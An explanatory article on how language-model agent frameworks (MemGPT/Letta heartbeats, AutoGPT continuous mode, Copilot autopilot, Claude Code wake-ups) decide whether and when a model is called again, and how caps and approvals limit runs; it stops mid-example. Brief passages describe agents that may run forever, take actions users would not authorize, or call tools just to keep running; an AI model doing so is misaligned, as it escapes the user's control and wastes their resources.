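# Heartbeat and self-continuation calls in language-model agent frameworks

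## How a language model comes to be called again

A large language model takes in one piece of text, produces another, and stops. It runs again only when a program calls it again. An agent framework is software that calls a model repeatedly so that the model can use tools, receive their results and continue a task. Since 2023, several frameworks have let the model's own output trigger the next call. MemGPT, a research system from the University of California, Berkeley, has a flag for this, which its developers called a heartbeat. Other frameworks keep calling the model until its output signals that the work is finished, and some give the model a tool for scheduling a later call. These arrangements determine how long an agent runs and who can stop it.

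### A single call

A *model call* is one run of the model on one input. The *harness* is the program around the model. It builds the input, carries out whatever the output requests, and decides when to call the model again. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the steps for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from fixed instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the conversation so far. The model's servers convert this text into tokens (integers that stand for entries in the model's vocabulary), sample new tokens from the model and translate them back into text. The result is either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request for the harness to do something, such as run a shell command. The harness has to carry out the request because the model cannot.

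The model keeps no memory of the conversation from one call to the next. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* explains that the interface is stateless, so a developer must send the full history with each request. For example, someone who has greeted the model and now wants to ask a question sends the greeting, the model's reply and the question. Anthropic also allows "synthetic" assistant messages, which a developer writes and places in the history as if the model had produced them.

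Some services can store the history. OpenAI's interface accepts a reference to the previous response, and Anthropic is testing message threads, which expire five minutes after the last request. The harness then doesn't have to resend the same text, but each call still starts from a text that some program has put together. Bolin explains that Codex doesn't use this kind of storage, mainly to keep requests stateless and to serve customers who do not allow OpenAI to retain their data.

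Because each call resends the earlier text, the total number of tokens the model reads grows faster than the number of calls. If the first prompt holds *p* tokens and each round of output and tool results adds *d* more, the model reads *p* + (*k* − 1)*d* tokens on the *k*th call and *np* + *dn*(*n* − 1)/2 tokens over *n* calls. With a first prompt of 5,000 tokens that grows by 1,000 a round, it reads 24,000 tokens on the twentieth call and 290,000 over all twenty. Bolin acknowledges that the data Codex sends grows quadratically in this way. Running the model takes more resources than sending the data, and prompt caching reduces the computation required. The provider keeps the computation for the beginning of a prompt and reuses it if the next prompt begins with exactly the same text. With cache hits, the computation needed for sampling grows linearly. Codex therefore adds to the end of the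 prompt wherever it can and leaves the earlier part unchanged. Even with caching, a call made when nothing has changed since the last one uses some computation, which matters a good deal for agents that wait.

### The basic loop

Stripped of error handling, the harness of a tool-using agent looks like this:

```
1  context = instructions
2  repeat forever:
3      context += wait_for_trigger()      # user message, timer or event
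4      repeat:
5          output = model(context)        # one model call
6          context += output
7          if not requests_more(output) or cap_reached(): break   # WHETHER
8          context += run_tools(output)   # FROM WHAT TEXT
9          wait(delay)                    # WHEN (delay is usually 0)
```

Anthropic's guide to its Agent SDK, a package for building on the loop inside the coding agent Claude Code, gives an example that matches these lines. A user asks the agent to fix the failing tests in a file. The first output requests a run of the test suite; the harness runs it and appends the result, which shows three failures. The second output requests the contents of two files. The third requests an edit and another test run, and all the tests pass. The fourth is plain text reporting the fix. It contains no tool call, so the inner loop ends after the check on line 7.

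The model ran four times, although to the user the agent seemed to be running throughout. While the test suite was executing, the harness was waiting for it and the model was doing nothing for this user. An agent that has supposedly been running for hours or days is also a series of model calls with gaps between them, and someone with access to the harness's log can count the calls. *The agent loop*, GitHub's documentation for the command-line version of its Copilot agent, explains how to do this. The log holds one pair of start and end markers for each model call, and there are no hidden calls for planning or for checking whether the task is complete.

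Most of the vocabulary for such agents can be defined from the nine lines. An *outside trigger* is anything that arrives at line 3 without the model requesting it. *MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders et al., 2023) gives a fairly full list: a message from the user, an alert that the user has logged in or finished uploading a document, a system warning that the context is nearly full, and an event on a regular schedule. A *turn* is everything between the trigger and the `break`, after which control returns to the trigger's source. The example was one turn of four model calls.

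Manuals define "turn" differently. Bolin uses it for everything from the user's input to the final message, which is also its meaning below. GitHub and Anthropic count each model call, together with the tool results it leads to, as a separate turn. Under that definition, setting `max_turns=2` in the Agent SDK would have ended the example after two calls, before the edit.

A *continuation request* is any part of the model's output that the harness treats as a request for another call. In the example, the tool call itself was the continuation request. In MemGPT, a tool call leads to another model call only if the output also sets the heartbeat flag. To *yield* is to end the turn, so that the model does not run again until the next trigger; Packer and colleagues use the word for a function call without the flag. The *stop condition* is the rule at line 7 together with whoever judges that it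 has been met. As written above, the rule is met when the output contains no continuation request or when the loop has reached a *cap*, a limit on calls, time or tokens that the harness enforces whatever the output contains.

### Whether, when and from what text

The capitalized words in the pseudocode mark the points where the next call depends on a decision. Descriptions of agents often attribute all of these decisions to "the agent", but different parties can make them.

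At line 7, code in the harness applies a rule to the model's output to determine whether there is a next call. Two of the sources describe this step in ways that seem to disagree. GitHub calls its harness "purely mechanical" and says the model decides when to stop. Letta, a company whose software evolved from MemGPT's code, writes that models still have no built-in way to determine whether to continue, and that the architecture around them remains responsible for this. Letta adds that developers now train models on multi-step tool use and on ending it, so the output is a better indication of whether to continue than it was in 2023. But the same output can still have different results under different rules. In an ordinary Copilot session, a plain-text reply ends the turn. In the unattended "autopilot" mode, if the model has not also marked the task as complete, the harness responds to such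 a reply with a message urging the model to continue.

In most loops, the timing of the next call hardly matters, because the delay at line 9 is zero and the call follows as soon as the tools return. It matters once a task involves waiting. A harness can delay the next call for some minutes, or it can end the turn and leave a scheduler to start another. A *wake-up* is a later call whose time was set in advance, either by a person who wrote an interval into a settings file or by the model through a tool made for the purpose. When the model sets a wake-up, the call comes after a yield, as with an outside trigger, but at the model's own request.

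The text is the least visible of these matters and the one the harness controls most. Usually line 8 appends a tool result and leaves the rest untouched, but a harness can make other changes. Codex opens each conversation with a message that describes the working directory and the shell, and it files this message under the user's role although no user wrote it. When the context grows past a set threshold, Codex replaces the conversation with a shorter list of items. The Agent SDK similarly summarises older messages, and Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may not be kept. An agent that has been waiting since morning can therefore be called again without the exact wording of what it was waiting for. The model can recover that wording only if the harness gives it a tool for searching old messages or files.

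After a yield, whatever sends the next trigger determines whether and when the model is called again. The trigger's content is the new text in that call.

### What "heartbeat" refers to

The word *heartbeat* has three meanings in writing about agents, and they have little in common beyond the idea of a pulse.

The oldest sense of "heartbeat" comes from distributed computing, where it means a signal that a machine or process sends at regular intervals to show that it is still alive. Gosmar, Coin and colleagues (2026) use the word this way in *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)*, a first draft from October 2026. Under their proposal, each agent registers with a status server, declares an interval of between 1 and 300 seconds, and posts a small message at that interval. If the messages stop, the server marks the agent as unreachable, since a program that has crashed cannot be relied on to report the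 crash. The messages should also carry a counter that rises whenever work advances, so that the server can detect an agent that is alive but stuck. None of this causes a model call. Gosmar and colleagues point out that an agent which exists only for a single invocation has no process to send heartbeats between invocations, and they recommend that a longer-lived component report on its behalf. This kind of heartbeat is therefore evidence about the harness or the machine it runs on, and it cannot show a model working between calls because no model runs then.

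In MemGPT, the heartbeat is a continuation request in the model's output. The model adds the argument `request_heartbeat=true` to a function call, and the harness calls the model again as soon as the function finishes. The harness tests for this request at line 7. The developers' documentation, Letta's *Heartbeats (legacy)*, credits the MemGPT paper with coining the term, but that can be true only of this meaning.

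OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, uses "heartbeat" for a turn that a timer starts. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat*, the default interval is thirty minutes. Each time the interval passes, the harness sends the model a standing prompt as a user message, and the model replies with a fixed code for silence if nothing needs attention. Nous Research's Hermes Agent has a similar command that works within one conversation. *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* explains that the user gives an interval and an instruction, and the instruction arrives as an ordinary user message whenever the interval has passed and the session is idle. The model requests none of these calls, so they enter the loop at line 3 as outside triggers.

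A missing heartbeat means different things in different systems. Under the Agent Status Protocol, it signals failure. In MemGPT, it is the normal end of a turn. In OpenClaw and Hermes Agent, it often means only that the agent was busy, because both systems skip or merge ticks that come due while the agent is doing other work.

MemGPT used the word "heartbeat" both for a call made by a timer and for a call requested by the model. PromptHub's *System instructions example for Letta (formerly MemGPT)* reproduces the instructions that later versions gave to the model. A single paragraph there states that the model's "brain" is "run in short bursts", that "timed heartbeat events" run it at regular intervals, and that the model can "also request heartbeat events" when it calls functions. A statement that an agent "has a heartbeat" could therefore mean that a timer calls it, that it can request its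 own calls, or only that it reports to a monitor.

### The build-watching task

A small example helps compare the mechanisms. A developer has just started a software build, which automatically compiles and tests a program, and writes to an agent, "Watch this build and tell me how it comes out." The build will take about eight minutes, but nobody has told the model this. The agent has a tool, `check_build`, which immediately returns "running", "passed" or "failed". This is an everyday request, and Nous Research illustrates its timer command with nearly the same one, about the automatic checks on a proposed code change.

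Fetching the status takes one tool call, but the model has nothing to do for most of the eight-minute wait. That is long enough for one of Anthropic's stored threads to expire if no request arrives. Some mechanism must call the model reasonably soon after the build ends, with a text that still includes the developer's request. A good mechanism makes few model calls during the wait and keeps the developer waiting only briefly once the result exists. It must also handle a build that hangs, in which case `check_build` returns "running" forever.

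## The heartbeat request in MemGPT and Letta

Packer and colleagues released MemGPT in October 2023. The standard version of GPT-4, the model behind their reference implementation, could then read about 8,000 tokens in one call. They wanted agents to be able to use far more text, such as months of conversation or a large collection of documents. MemGPT keeps most of this text in databases outside the model's input. The model gets functions for searching the databases and for editing a small set of notes that always stays in the input. Packer and colleagues compare this to an operating system, which moves data between a computer's memory and its disk.

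One search is often not enough, because results come in pages and the answer to one query may supply the search term for the next. The model therefore has to run several times before the user gets a reply, and it sets the heartbeat flag to request the extra runs.

### From event to yield

A turn in MemGPT goes through these steps:

1. An event arrives, such as a user message or a tick of a timer. The harness converts it to plain text and adds it to the model's input.
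2. The harness joins the parts of the input into a single string and calls the model.
3. The output names a function and gives its arguments. The harness checks that the output is valid and runs the function.
4. The harness adds the function's result to the input. If the function failed, it adds the error message instead.
5. If the function call included `request_heartbeat=true`, the harness returns to step 2. Otherwise it yields.

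Letta's *MemGPT agents (legacy)* explains that these agents have no chat mode and can reach the user only by calling a function, `send_message`. A developer can add other messaging functions so the same agent can write to people over several channels. The instructions that PromptHub reproduces state that the user sees only what the model sends through `send_message`. Because every action is a function call, the harness can add its own arguments to the functions. Letta names two: `thinking`, where the model writes out its reasoning, and `request_heartbeat`.

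When the flag is true, Letta's server finishes running the tool, then restarts the loop with a system message that acknowledges the request. The new input therefore includes both the tool's result and the reason for the call.

The flag is part of the function call, so the model has to set it before seeing what the function returns. Packer and colleagues describe this as requesting control "ahead of time". If the model starts a search without the flag, its turn ends regardless of what the search finds. The harness still runs the search and stores the result, but the model reads it only after the next event.

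### A lookup, call by call

Suppose an agent's database holds key-value pairs. The key `a1` has the value `b2`, which is itself a key with the value `c3`, and `c3` is not a key. A search returns every pair that contains the search term. The user gives the agent `a1` and wants the value at the end of the chain.

| Model call | Function call in the output | `request_heartbeat` | What the harness does |
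|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `archival_memory_search("a1")` | true | Runs the search, adds "a1: b2" to the input, calls the model again |
| 2 | `archival_memory_search("b2")` | true | Adds "a1: b2" and "b2: c3", calls the model again |
| 3 | `archival_memory_search("c3")` | true | Adds "b2: c3", calls the model again |
| 4 | `send_message("c3")` | not set | Delivers the message and yields |

The agent needs the third search to confirm that `c3` never occurs as a key and that the chain has ended. The turn takes four model calls, and the user sees one message.

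If the second output had lacked the flag, the harness would have run the search, added "b2: c3" to the input and stopped. The user would have received nothing, because no output had called `send_message`. The lookup would have stayed half-finished until the user wrote again or a timer fired.

Agents also need the flag in ordinary conversation. The README in Letta's code repository shows a short session in which a user tells the agent that their name is Brad, not Chad. The agent replaces the name in its notes, then apologizes. It makes these two function calls in separate outputs, so the first must have led to another model call. Otherwise, Brad would have had to write again to get the apology.

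### The nested key-value experiment

Packer and colleagues turned this kind of lookup into a test. They generated 140 key-value pairs of random 128-bit identifiers, about 8,000 tokens in total. In the easiest version, the starting key's value was not itself a key. In harder versions, the model had to follow a chain of up to four nesting levels. The test used 30 arrangements of the pairs, which varied the positions of the starting key and the later keys.

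GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, without MemGPT, received all the pairs in the prompt, with an instruction to look up any value that was also a key. Both did well when there was no nesting. GPT-3.5 fell to 0 percent accuracy at one level of nesting, mainly because it returned the first value it found. GPT-4's accuracy declined more slowly and reached 0 percent at four levels. It often stopped partway through the chain and returned a value from an earlier level. The number of levels did not affect MemGPT's accuracy.

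All the pairs fitted into GPT-4's input, so its failures were not due to a lack of space. GPT-4 had to follow the whole chain within one answer, while MemGPT could search for each link separately and read the result before the next search. The experiment is therefore good evidence for calling a model repeatedly, but weaker evidence for the heartbeat flag in particular, since any harness that called the model again after each search would have allowed the same procedure.

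The prompts also differed. MemGPT's prompt included an instruction, in capital letters, not to stop searching until it had verified that the value was not a key. The prompt for the other models explained nested lookups with an example but did not require this last check. The figures are also from 2023. Many current models generate reasoning before they answer, which may let them follow such a chain in a single call.

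In a second experiment in the same paper, the model often returned control to the user too early. Packer and colleagues loaded Wikipedia articles into the database and asked factual questions, 50 for each setting they tested. The article with the answer often ranked below the first dozen search results. MemGPT could in principle page through the results until it found the right article, and Packer and colleagues had instructed it to keep searching and told it that the answer was always in the database. But it often stopped after a few pages and asked the user to narrow the question. No user was there to reply, so the experimenters counted these cases as failures. MemGPT's average accuracy on this task was lower than that of GPT-4 alone. Packer and colleagues attribute this to the space that MemGPT's instructions and function descriptions take up in the input, but they also expected that further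 instructions against returning control to the user would help.

In the key-value test, the prompt contained an exact rule for when to stop searching, and the model could check whether it was met by running one more query. The document task had no such rule, and a page of irrelevant results does not show whether the next page is worth reading. This may be why the same mechanism worked so much better in the key-value test, although the paper does not test that explanation.

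### Who can cause the next call

The heartbeat flag defaults to false. Letta describes MemGPT agents as terminating by default and contrasts them with ReAct, an earlier design in which the loop continues unless the model signals that it should end. If a MemGPT agent omits the flag by accident, it stops too soon, and the user may have to prompt it to continue. Omitting the flag can't make the agent run too long, because each further call needs a new request.

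When a tool call fails while running, the harness generates a heartbeat regardless of how the model set the flag. For example, if a model tries to add a line to notes that are already full, the harness calls it again with the error message, and the model can shorten the notes or try something else. Without the automatic heartbeat, a failed call with no flag would end the turn, and the model would not receive the error message until the next event.

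The exception also means that a turn does not always end when the model omits the flag. If a tool is broken and the model keeps trying it, the harness calls the model again after every failure. The model can end the loop by making a tool call that succeeds and does not carry the flag, such as a message telling the user about the fault. A cap in the harness can also end the run.

Other calls start outside the turn. According to the instructions that PromptHub reproduces, the timed events are meant to imitate the way a person can keep thinking between conversations. Packer and colleagues' README for an early version of MemGPT also lists a command, `/heartbeat`, that lets the user send the agent a heartbeat message by hand, and another that sends a warning about its memory. A heartbeat could therefore come from the model, the error handling, a timer or the user, and only those from the model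 depended on a request in its output.

Early versions also had a tool called `pause_heartbeats`. Letta's README lists it among the eight tools of a newly created agent but does not describe it. It most likely suspended the timed heartbeats, because a model can avoid requesting a heartbeat by leaving the flag at false. If so, the model could use it to pause calls that someone else had scheduled, but not to schedule any. Letta's later description of the same architecture omits it from the list of basic tools.

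Developers also had some control over the sequence, because MemGPT-style agents in Letta support *tool rules*, which force tool calls to follow a set pattern. Sending a message to the user was itself a tool call, so a developer could require, for instance, that it follow a call to a particular tool.

### Waiting for the build

The flag can't delay the next call. An immediate call suits a search but not the build-watching task. If the agent calls `check_build` with the flag set, the tool returns "running" and the harness immediately calls the model again. To keep watching, the model has to keep calling `check_build` with the flag set until the build ends.

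If each round takes five seconds, an eight-minute build leads to about 96 model calls, nearly all of which find that nothing has changed. If the first input holds 2,000 tokens and each round adds 100, the input reaches 8,000 tokens at the 61st call, five minutes into the build. That would have filled GPT-4's entire input in 2023. As the input fills, MemGPT warns the model and then removes or summarizes the oldest part of the conversation, which here includes the developer's request to watch the build. The model can copy the request into its notes when the warning arrives, or search the full conversation later, but in either case it must take the right action in the middle of a long series of identical checks.

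The model can instead check once without setting the flag. The harness then yields, and if no further event arrives, the developer never learns the result of the build. A timed event can prevent this, since the model can check again each time the timer fires. However, whoever set the timer chose the interval, and they may have known nothing about the build.

A developer could get around the limitation by changing the tool. If `check_build` returned only when the build had finished, a single call with the flag set would be enough, because the harness would wait for the result and then call the model with it. A tool that waits a minute before returning would space out the checks, but the model could choose the length of the delay only if the developer had provided an argument for it. Neither approach handles a build that hangs. The slow version of `check_build` would never return, and the version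 that returns immediately would let the agent keep checking forever unless the model stopped or a cap ended the run.

### Why Letta dropped heartbeats

In late 2025 Letta introduced `letta_v1_agent`, a design without heartbeats or `send_message`. The model now writes to the user in ordinary text. Under the default instructions in Letta's *Architecture migration guide*, the model continues by calling another tool and yields by ending its response without a tool call. Most agents now use this tool-calling loop.

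Letta's main reason is that developers now train models differently. When MemGPT appeared, the harness had to provide a way for a model to reason before acting and to make a series of tool calls. Current models learn to do both in training. Letta argues that an agent works best when its design resembles the examples its model was trained on. The standard pattern has no special argument for requesting the next call, and a model trained on that pattern needs less explanation of how the loop works.

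The old design also had practical problems. Every action required a valid tool call, so a model that could not produce them reliably could not run the agent. In 2023, Packer and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 regularly produced incorrect calls and that versions of Llama 2 called functions that did not exist. In its notes for version 0.12, Letta reports that some services for running open models returned no tool calls, which made the agents unusable. It also reports that agents running on Claude sometimes produced reasoning but no message, and that GPT-5 models performed poorly. Letta expects the new design to resolve many of these problems.

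Letta says the change significantly improves performance with models such as GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, but its announcement gives no measurements. The new design also uses the models' built-in reasoning in place of the `thinking` argument and connects to OpenAI's models through a newer interface, so it is unclear how much of the improvement, if any, came from removing the heartbeat flag.

Under the new rule, every tool call leads to another model call, so the model always receives the tool's result. It can no longer end a turn with a tool call, even when it does not need the result. If a timer starts a MemGPT agent that only has to file a note, the agent needs one model call, in which it writes the note and leaves the flag at false to end its turn. An agent under the new rule needs a second model call to end its turn with a response that uses no tool.

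Letta lists several losses from the change. Models without built-in reasoning no longer write out any reasoning, because the `thinking` argument is gone. Model providers often encrypt built-in reasoning, so developers can't edit it or pass it to another provider's model. Tool rules no longer apply to messages, so developers can't require a message after a given tool call. Letta still supports the old architecture and advises developers not to move an agent if important parts of their systems depend on heartbeats or `send_message`.

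Migrating an existing agent can also cause it to run for too long. The migration guide lists "infinite loops" as a possible problem and suggests that the agent may be trying to reproduce its old heartbeat behavior. Updating the agent's instructions is optional during migration, so its prompt may still describe heartbeats afterward. A model following that prompt might call tools just to keep running, and the new harness would treat each call as a request to continue. The guide recommends clearer instructions about when to stop.

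The last loss affects agents that run repeatedly without a user. According to Letta's release notes, the new agents "won't independently trigger repeated execution", and developers who need periodic processing must arrange it through their own prompting or scheduling. The old flag could not provide this either, because it only requested an immediate call; timed events triggered the periodic runs. But the old instructions told the model that such events existed and what they were for. A developer who wants periodic runs now has to set up the schedule and also explain to the model why it is running when nobody has written to it. Letta still supports its "sleep-time" agents, which reorganize another agent's memory in the background, and its later coding agent, Letta Code, has a separate tool that lets the model schedule its own wake-up.

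## Loops that go on until the model stops: AutoGPT and the tool-calling loop

A MemGPT agent normally runs again only if its output requests another call. AutoGPT, an open-source program from 2023, instead called the model again after almost any output, until the model, the user or a limit ended the run. Most agents now use a rule between these two, in which a tool call leads to another model call and a plain reply ends the turn.

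### One pass through AutoGPT's loop

An AutoGPT user gives the agent a name, a description and some goals. The 2023 code of Auto-GPT, as its developers then spelled it, repeats these steps:

1. The program calls the model with the goals, the history so far and a closing instruction to determine the next command.
2. The model replies in JSON, a structured text format, with the name of one command and its arguments.
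3. The program shows the command to the user and waits for authorization.
4. The program runs the command, adds the result to the history and returns to step 1.

At step 3 the user can type `y` to authorize the command or `n` to exit the program. Typing `y -5` authorizes five commands, including the one on the screen, and the program doesn't ask again until it has run them all. The program treats any other text as feedback, drops the proposed command, and gives the model the feedback in place of a result.

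The program makes the next call without needing a request in the model's output. If the reply contains no command, the program adds an error message to the history and calls the model again. The `do_nothing` command returns "No action performed." and leads to another call like any other command.

The model can end the run with the command `task_complete`, which in Auto-GPT's command code prints "Shutting down..." and quits the program. If the model wrote `finished` instead, the program would report an unknown command and call the model again. Unlike a MemGPT agent, the model can't yield by ending its turn and leaving the program waiting for the user's next message.

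### Continuous mode

With the option `--continuous`, the program skips step 3 and runs each command as soon as the model proposes it. In AutoGPT's user guide, the developers recommend against this mode and warn that it "may cause your AI to run forever" or take actions that the user would not usually authorize. The user can exit by pressing Ctrl+C.

In the default mode, the program returns to step 1 after every command, so the loop could run forever if the user kept typing `y` to approve each one. Continuous mode removes this approval step, and with it the user's chance to stop or correct the run between calls. It doesn't give the model a new way to request a call.

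By default, the model needs the user's authorization to stop with `task_complete`, as it does for every other command. A user who thinks the work is unfinished can type a comment instead, and the loop goes on. In continuous mode, the program quits as soon as the model calls `task_complete`.

A second option, `--continuous-limit`, caps the number of passes through the loop. A limit of 50 allows 50 model calls, whether or not they achieve anything, and then the run ends. A limit of zero means no cap. Typing `y -50` in the default mode also lets 50 commands run unattended, but afterward the program asks the user again instead of ending the run.

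### The tool-calling loop

In the tool-calling loop, the harness treats every tool call as a request to continue and ends the turn when a reply contains no tool call. The model therefore doesn't have to signal separately that it is continuing or stopping.

The request to continue is therefore implicit, and it costs money. In *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses*, Park, Yu and colleagues (2026) analyzed records of coding agents. They point out that a simple text search in a conversation of 100,000 tokens can cost as much as 10,000 tokens of new input, even with caching, because the model reads the whole conversation again. In their own benchmark runs, tasks took an average of 8 to 72 model calls, depending on the model and the benchmark. Several tool calls in one output lead to only one further model call, so a model that needs three files can save money by requesting them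 together.

A reply with no tool call ends the turn, whether it contains a report of success, a question or an admission of failure. Copilot's harness therefore emits `session.idle` every time the loop ends, and `session.task_complete` only if the model has explicitly marked the task as complete. GitHub advises developers who build on Copilot to wait for `session.idle`, because in ordinary conversation the model may never send `session.task_complete`. Anthropic's Agent SDK labels the final result of a run to show whether the task succeeded or the run hit a limit.

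### Stopping and continuing by default

ReAct, the early design that Letta contrasts with MemGPT, came before models had built-in tool calling. According to Letta, ReAct prompted the model to write a thought, an action and, optionally, a token that ended the loop.

| Loop | After an action, with no other signal | How the model ends the loop |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | Calls the model again | Writes the stop token |
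| AutoGPT, continuous mode | Calls the model again | Issues `task_complete` |
| MemGPT | Yields, unless the tool failed | Leaves the heartbeat flag unset |
| Tool-calling loop | Calls the model again | Replies without a tool call |

The tool-calling loop continues by default after a tool call and stops by default after a message, so a model can stop too early or run too long. If it writes "Next I'll run the tests" but includes no tool call, the turn ends without running them. A model that has finished the work can also keep the loop going by calling tools for one more check after another.

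A turn that ends too early leaves work undone until someone notices, which may take a few seconds in a conversation or a whole night in an unattended job. A turn that goes on too long wastes money and may repeat actions such as sending a message. A loop that continues by default therefore needs a cap more than a MemGPT agent does.

### Instructions and training

The harness only checks the model's output for a tool call, but developers can use instructions to influence whether the model makes one. Park and colleagues print the full instructions that Codex sends. Codex tells the model to "keep going until the query is completely resolved" before it yields to the user, and to end its turn only when it is sure the problem is solved. In its default mode, Codex also tells the model to prefer making reasonable assumptions over stopping to ask questions.

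The same text sets different stopping points for particular cases. If the user has to approve actions, the model should usually hold off on running tests, suggest them as a next step and let the user confirm. If Codex is running without approvals, the model should run the tests itself and do whatever else it needs to make sure the task is complete. It may try up to three times to format its code correctly, after which it should hand over a correct solution and mention the formatting problem. The harness uses the same condition to end the turn in all these cases.

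Developers also train models on when to stop, and the instructions may matter less with recent models than they once did. Park and colleagues ran five models on 100 programming and terminal tasks in Claude Code, Codex and two very simple harnesses. One of the simple harnesses had no system instructions and only a tool for running shell commands. The models solved about as many tasks in it as in the commercial harnesses, and some did better. They kept working long enough to solve these tasks without being told to keep going.

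The experiment compared whole harnesses, though, so it can't isolate the effect of one instruction. Every harness also had an extra tool for submitting the finished work, which gave the models an explicit way to finish. Park and colleagues measured whether the solutions were correct and what they cost. A model that solved a task and then made ten more calls to check it would have scored the same on correctness as one that stopped immediately.

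### Copilot's autopilot mode

GitHub Copilot's *autopilot* mode closely resembles AutoGPT's continuous mode. A plain reply ends the run only if the model has also called a tool named `task_complete`, the same name as AutoGPT's old command. Otherwise the harness sends a message under the user's role to keep the model working, and the loop starts again. The message includes the instruction "stop planning and start implementing", which suggests that GitHub had seen models announce work and then stop. It also includes an instruction not to mark the task as complete while questions, errors or further steps remain.

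The harness checks only whether the model called the tool, not the work itself, so the model can still end the run at any point. Some systems add an outside checker that can reject the call. Autopilot still changes the ordinary loop more than AutoGPT's continuous mode did, because it makes calls that would not happen in an ordinary Copilot session. Continuous mode only removed a pause between calls that the program would have made anyway.

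GitHub also separates two decisions that AutoGPT combined. In AutoGPT, `y` both approved an action and kept the loop going. In Copilot, `--allow-all` lets the model act without approval, and `--autopilot` keeps the loop going after a plain reply. With `--allow-all` alone, Copilot still stops at decision points to ask what to do. With `--autopilot` but without full permissions, Copilot continues but automatically denies any action that needs approval. GitHub recommends granting all permissions, but warns that Copilot can then alter and delete files.

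An autopilot run ends when the model judges the task complete, a problem prevents further progress, the user presses Ctrl+C, or the run reaches its continuation limit. GitHub's *Delegating tasks to Copilot* gives an example with full permissions and a limit of 10, set with `--max-autopilot-continues 10`. This limit counts something different from AutoGPT's. GitHub's *Command-line commands* defines it as the maximum number of continuation messages, which the harness sends only after the model stops without marking the task complete. The loop in the example can restart ten times, with any number of model calls in each stretch, because a model that kept calling tools and never gave a plain reply would use no continuations.

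GitHub's spring 2026 release notes for version 1.0.40 give the default limit as five continuation messages, but its command reference lists the default as unlimited. It is safer to set the limit explicitly before leaving Copilot running unattended.

A spending cap covers the case the continuation limit misses. GitHub's *Set AI credit session limits in Copilot CLI and SDK* (2026) describes a limit on the credits a session uses, including those for subagents (helper agents that the main agent starts) and for background work such as summarizing the conversation. Reaching the limit ends an unattended run. In an interactive session, Copilot prompts the user to raise or adjust the limit and can then continue where it stopped. GitHub calls it a soft cap, so a session may go somewhat over.

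### Polling or sleeping through the build

None of these loops has a built-in way to wait. In AutoGPT's continuous mode, an agent watching the build would make about 96 checks, the same as a MemGPT agent that keeps setting its flag. A continuous limit of 50 would end the run after roughly four minutes, before the build finished. In the default mode, the developer would have to authorize the checks, singly or in batches, and so would gain little over watching the build themselves.

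An agent in a tool-calling loop can poll in the same way. Suppose the developer asks for this at the end of a long session, with 100,000 tokens in the conversation. Park and colleagues paid $0.22 per million tokens read from the cache for Claude Opus 5.5. At that price, 96 checks would cost about $2.10 just to reread the conversation.

The model can also block the loop by running a shell command that sleeps for some minutes and then checks the build. The harness doesn't call the model again until the command returns. Even if the provider's cache expires during the sleep, reprocessing the 100,000 tokens costs about $0.55. But the model has to set the length of the sleep in advance, and a twenty-minute sleep would keep the developer waiting for twelve minutes after the build had finished.

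If the build's status is available from the shell, the model can write a short script that checks it every ten seconds, without further model calls, and returns when the build ends. But harnesses limit how long such a command can block the loop. Claude Code limits an ordinary command to two minutes by default, or up to ten if the model asks for more. Codex returns control after at most 30 seconds, and the model can then wait for further output in steps of between five seconds and five minutes. With the longest waits, Codex needs about four model calls for the whole build, including the final reply. If the build hangs, these limits let the model eventually run again and report that there is still no result.

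The worst choice is to reply "It's still running, I'll check again in a few minutes." In an ordinary tool-calling loop, that reply ends the turn, and the agent never checks again unless something else calls the model. In autopilot, the continuation message would arrive immediately. If the model checked once and gave a similar reply each time, it would use up a limit of five continuations after six checks, about a minute into the build.

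GitHub changed this in version 1.0.60, where the continuation message waits for background shell commands to finish. The model can now start its checking script in the background and reply to the developer, and the harness will call it again when the script exits. Claude Code also calls the model again when a background command exits, and instructs the model not to poll in the meantime. This works well for a build that ends, but if the build hangs, the script never exits and the harness never calls the model again, unless the model gave the script a time limit.

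## Tools that let a model set its next wake-up

A model can delay its next call by running a shell command that sleeps or, in some harnesses, by using a scheduling tool. Both appear in a log as several minutes without model calls, but the loop is in a different state during that time.

### Blocking waits and wake-ups

In a *blocking wait*, the turn stays open at line 8 of the basic loop until the command returns. With a wake-up, the model requests a later call and ends its turn, and the harness goes back to line 3. At the requested time, the harness starts a new turn with a prompt that the model or someone else wrote earlier.

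Ending the turn leaves the agent free for other work. A developer waiting for a build can ask an unrelated question, and the harness starts a separate turn to answer it. During a blocking wait, the model can't answer until the command returns or the developer interrupts it. Other scheduled tasks also wait, because Claude Code's scheduler sends prompts only between turns.

A scheduled wake-up also allows a longer wait than a blocking command, up to an hour rather than ten minutes in Claude Code. However, the scheduler must be running when the wake-up is due. Claude Code's scheduler is part of the session, so closing the terminal stops it unless the user has moved the session to the background.

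Neither method avoids the cost of an expired prompt cache. Anthropic's *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform* advises developers not to block on tools that run for longer than the cache lasts, because the next call has to write the conversation to the cache again at 1.25 times the normal input price. A wake-up after the cache expires has the same cost, and Anthropic's instructions on choosing a delay are largely about avoiding it.

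### ScheduleWakeup in Claude Code

Claude Code's `/loop` command runs a prompt repeatedly while a session is open. If the user types `/loop 5m` and a task, the task runs every five minutes. If the user leaves out the interval, the command starts a *self-paced loop*, in which the model chooses the delay before each new run with a tool called `ScheduleWakeup`. According to Anthropic, the model picks short waits while a build is finishing or a proposed code change is active, and longer ones when nothing is pending.

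Park and colleagues print the description of the tool that Claude Code version 2.1.309 sends to the model. It has five fields:

| Field | What the model supplies | What Claude Code does with it |
|---|---|---|
| `delaySeconds` | The number of seconds until the next wake-up | Raises anything under 60 to 60 and lowers anything over 3,600 to 3,600 |
| `reason` | A short sentence explaining the delay | Shows it to the user and records it in its usage data |
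| `prompt` | The text for the next run | Sends it to the model at the wake-up |
| `noop` | True if nothing has changed since the last check | Collapses consecutive quiet checks in the user's terminal |
| `stop` | True to end the loop | Cancels the pending wake-up |

The tool changes a delay outside the limits to the nearest limit instead of returning an error. A ten-second delay becomes one minute, and a one-day delay becomes one hour. A loop that monitors something that changes once a day will therefore wake at least 24 times between changes.

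Suppose the developer types `/loop watch this build and tell me how it comes out`. The loop could then run as follows:

1. The model calls `check_build`, which returns "running".
2. The model calls `ScheduleWakeup` with a delay of 270 seconds, a reason such as "the build is still running", the developer's prompt and `noop: true`.
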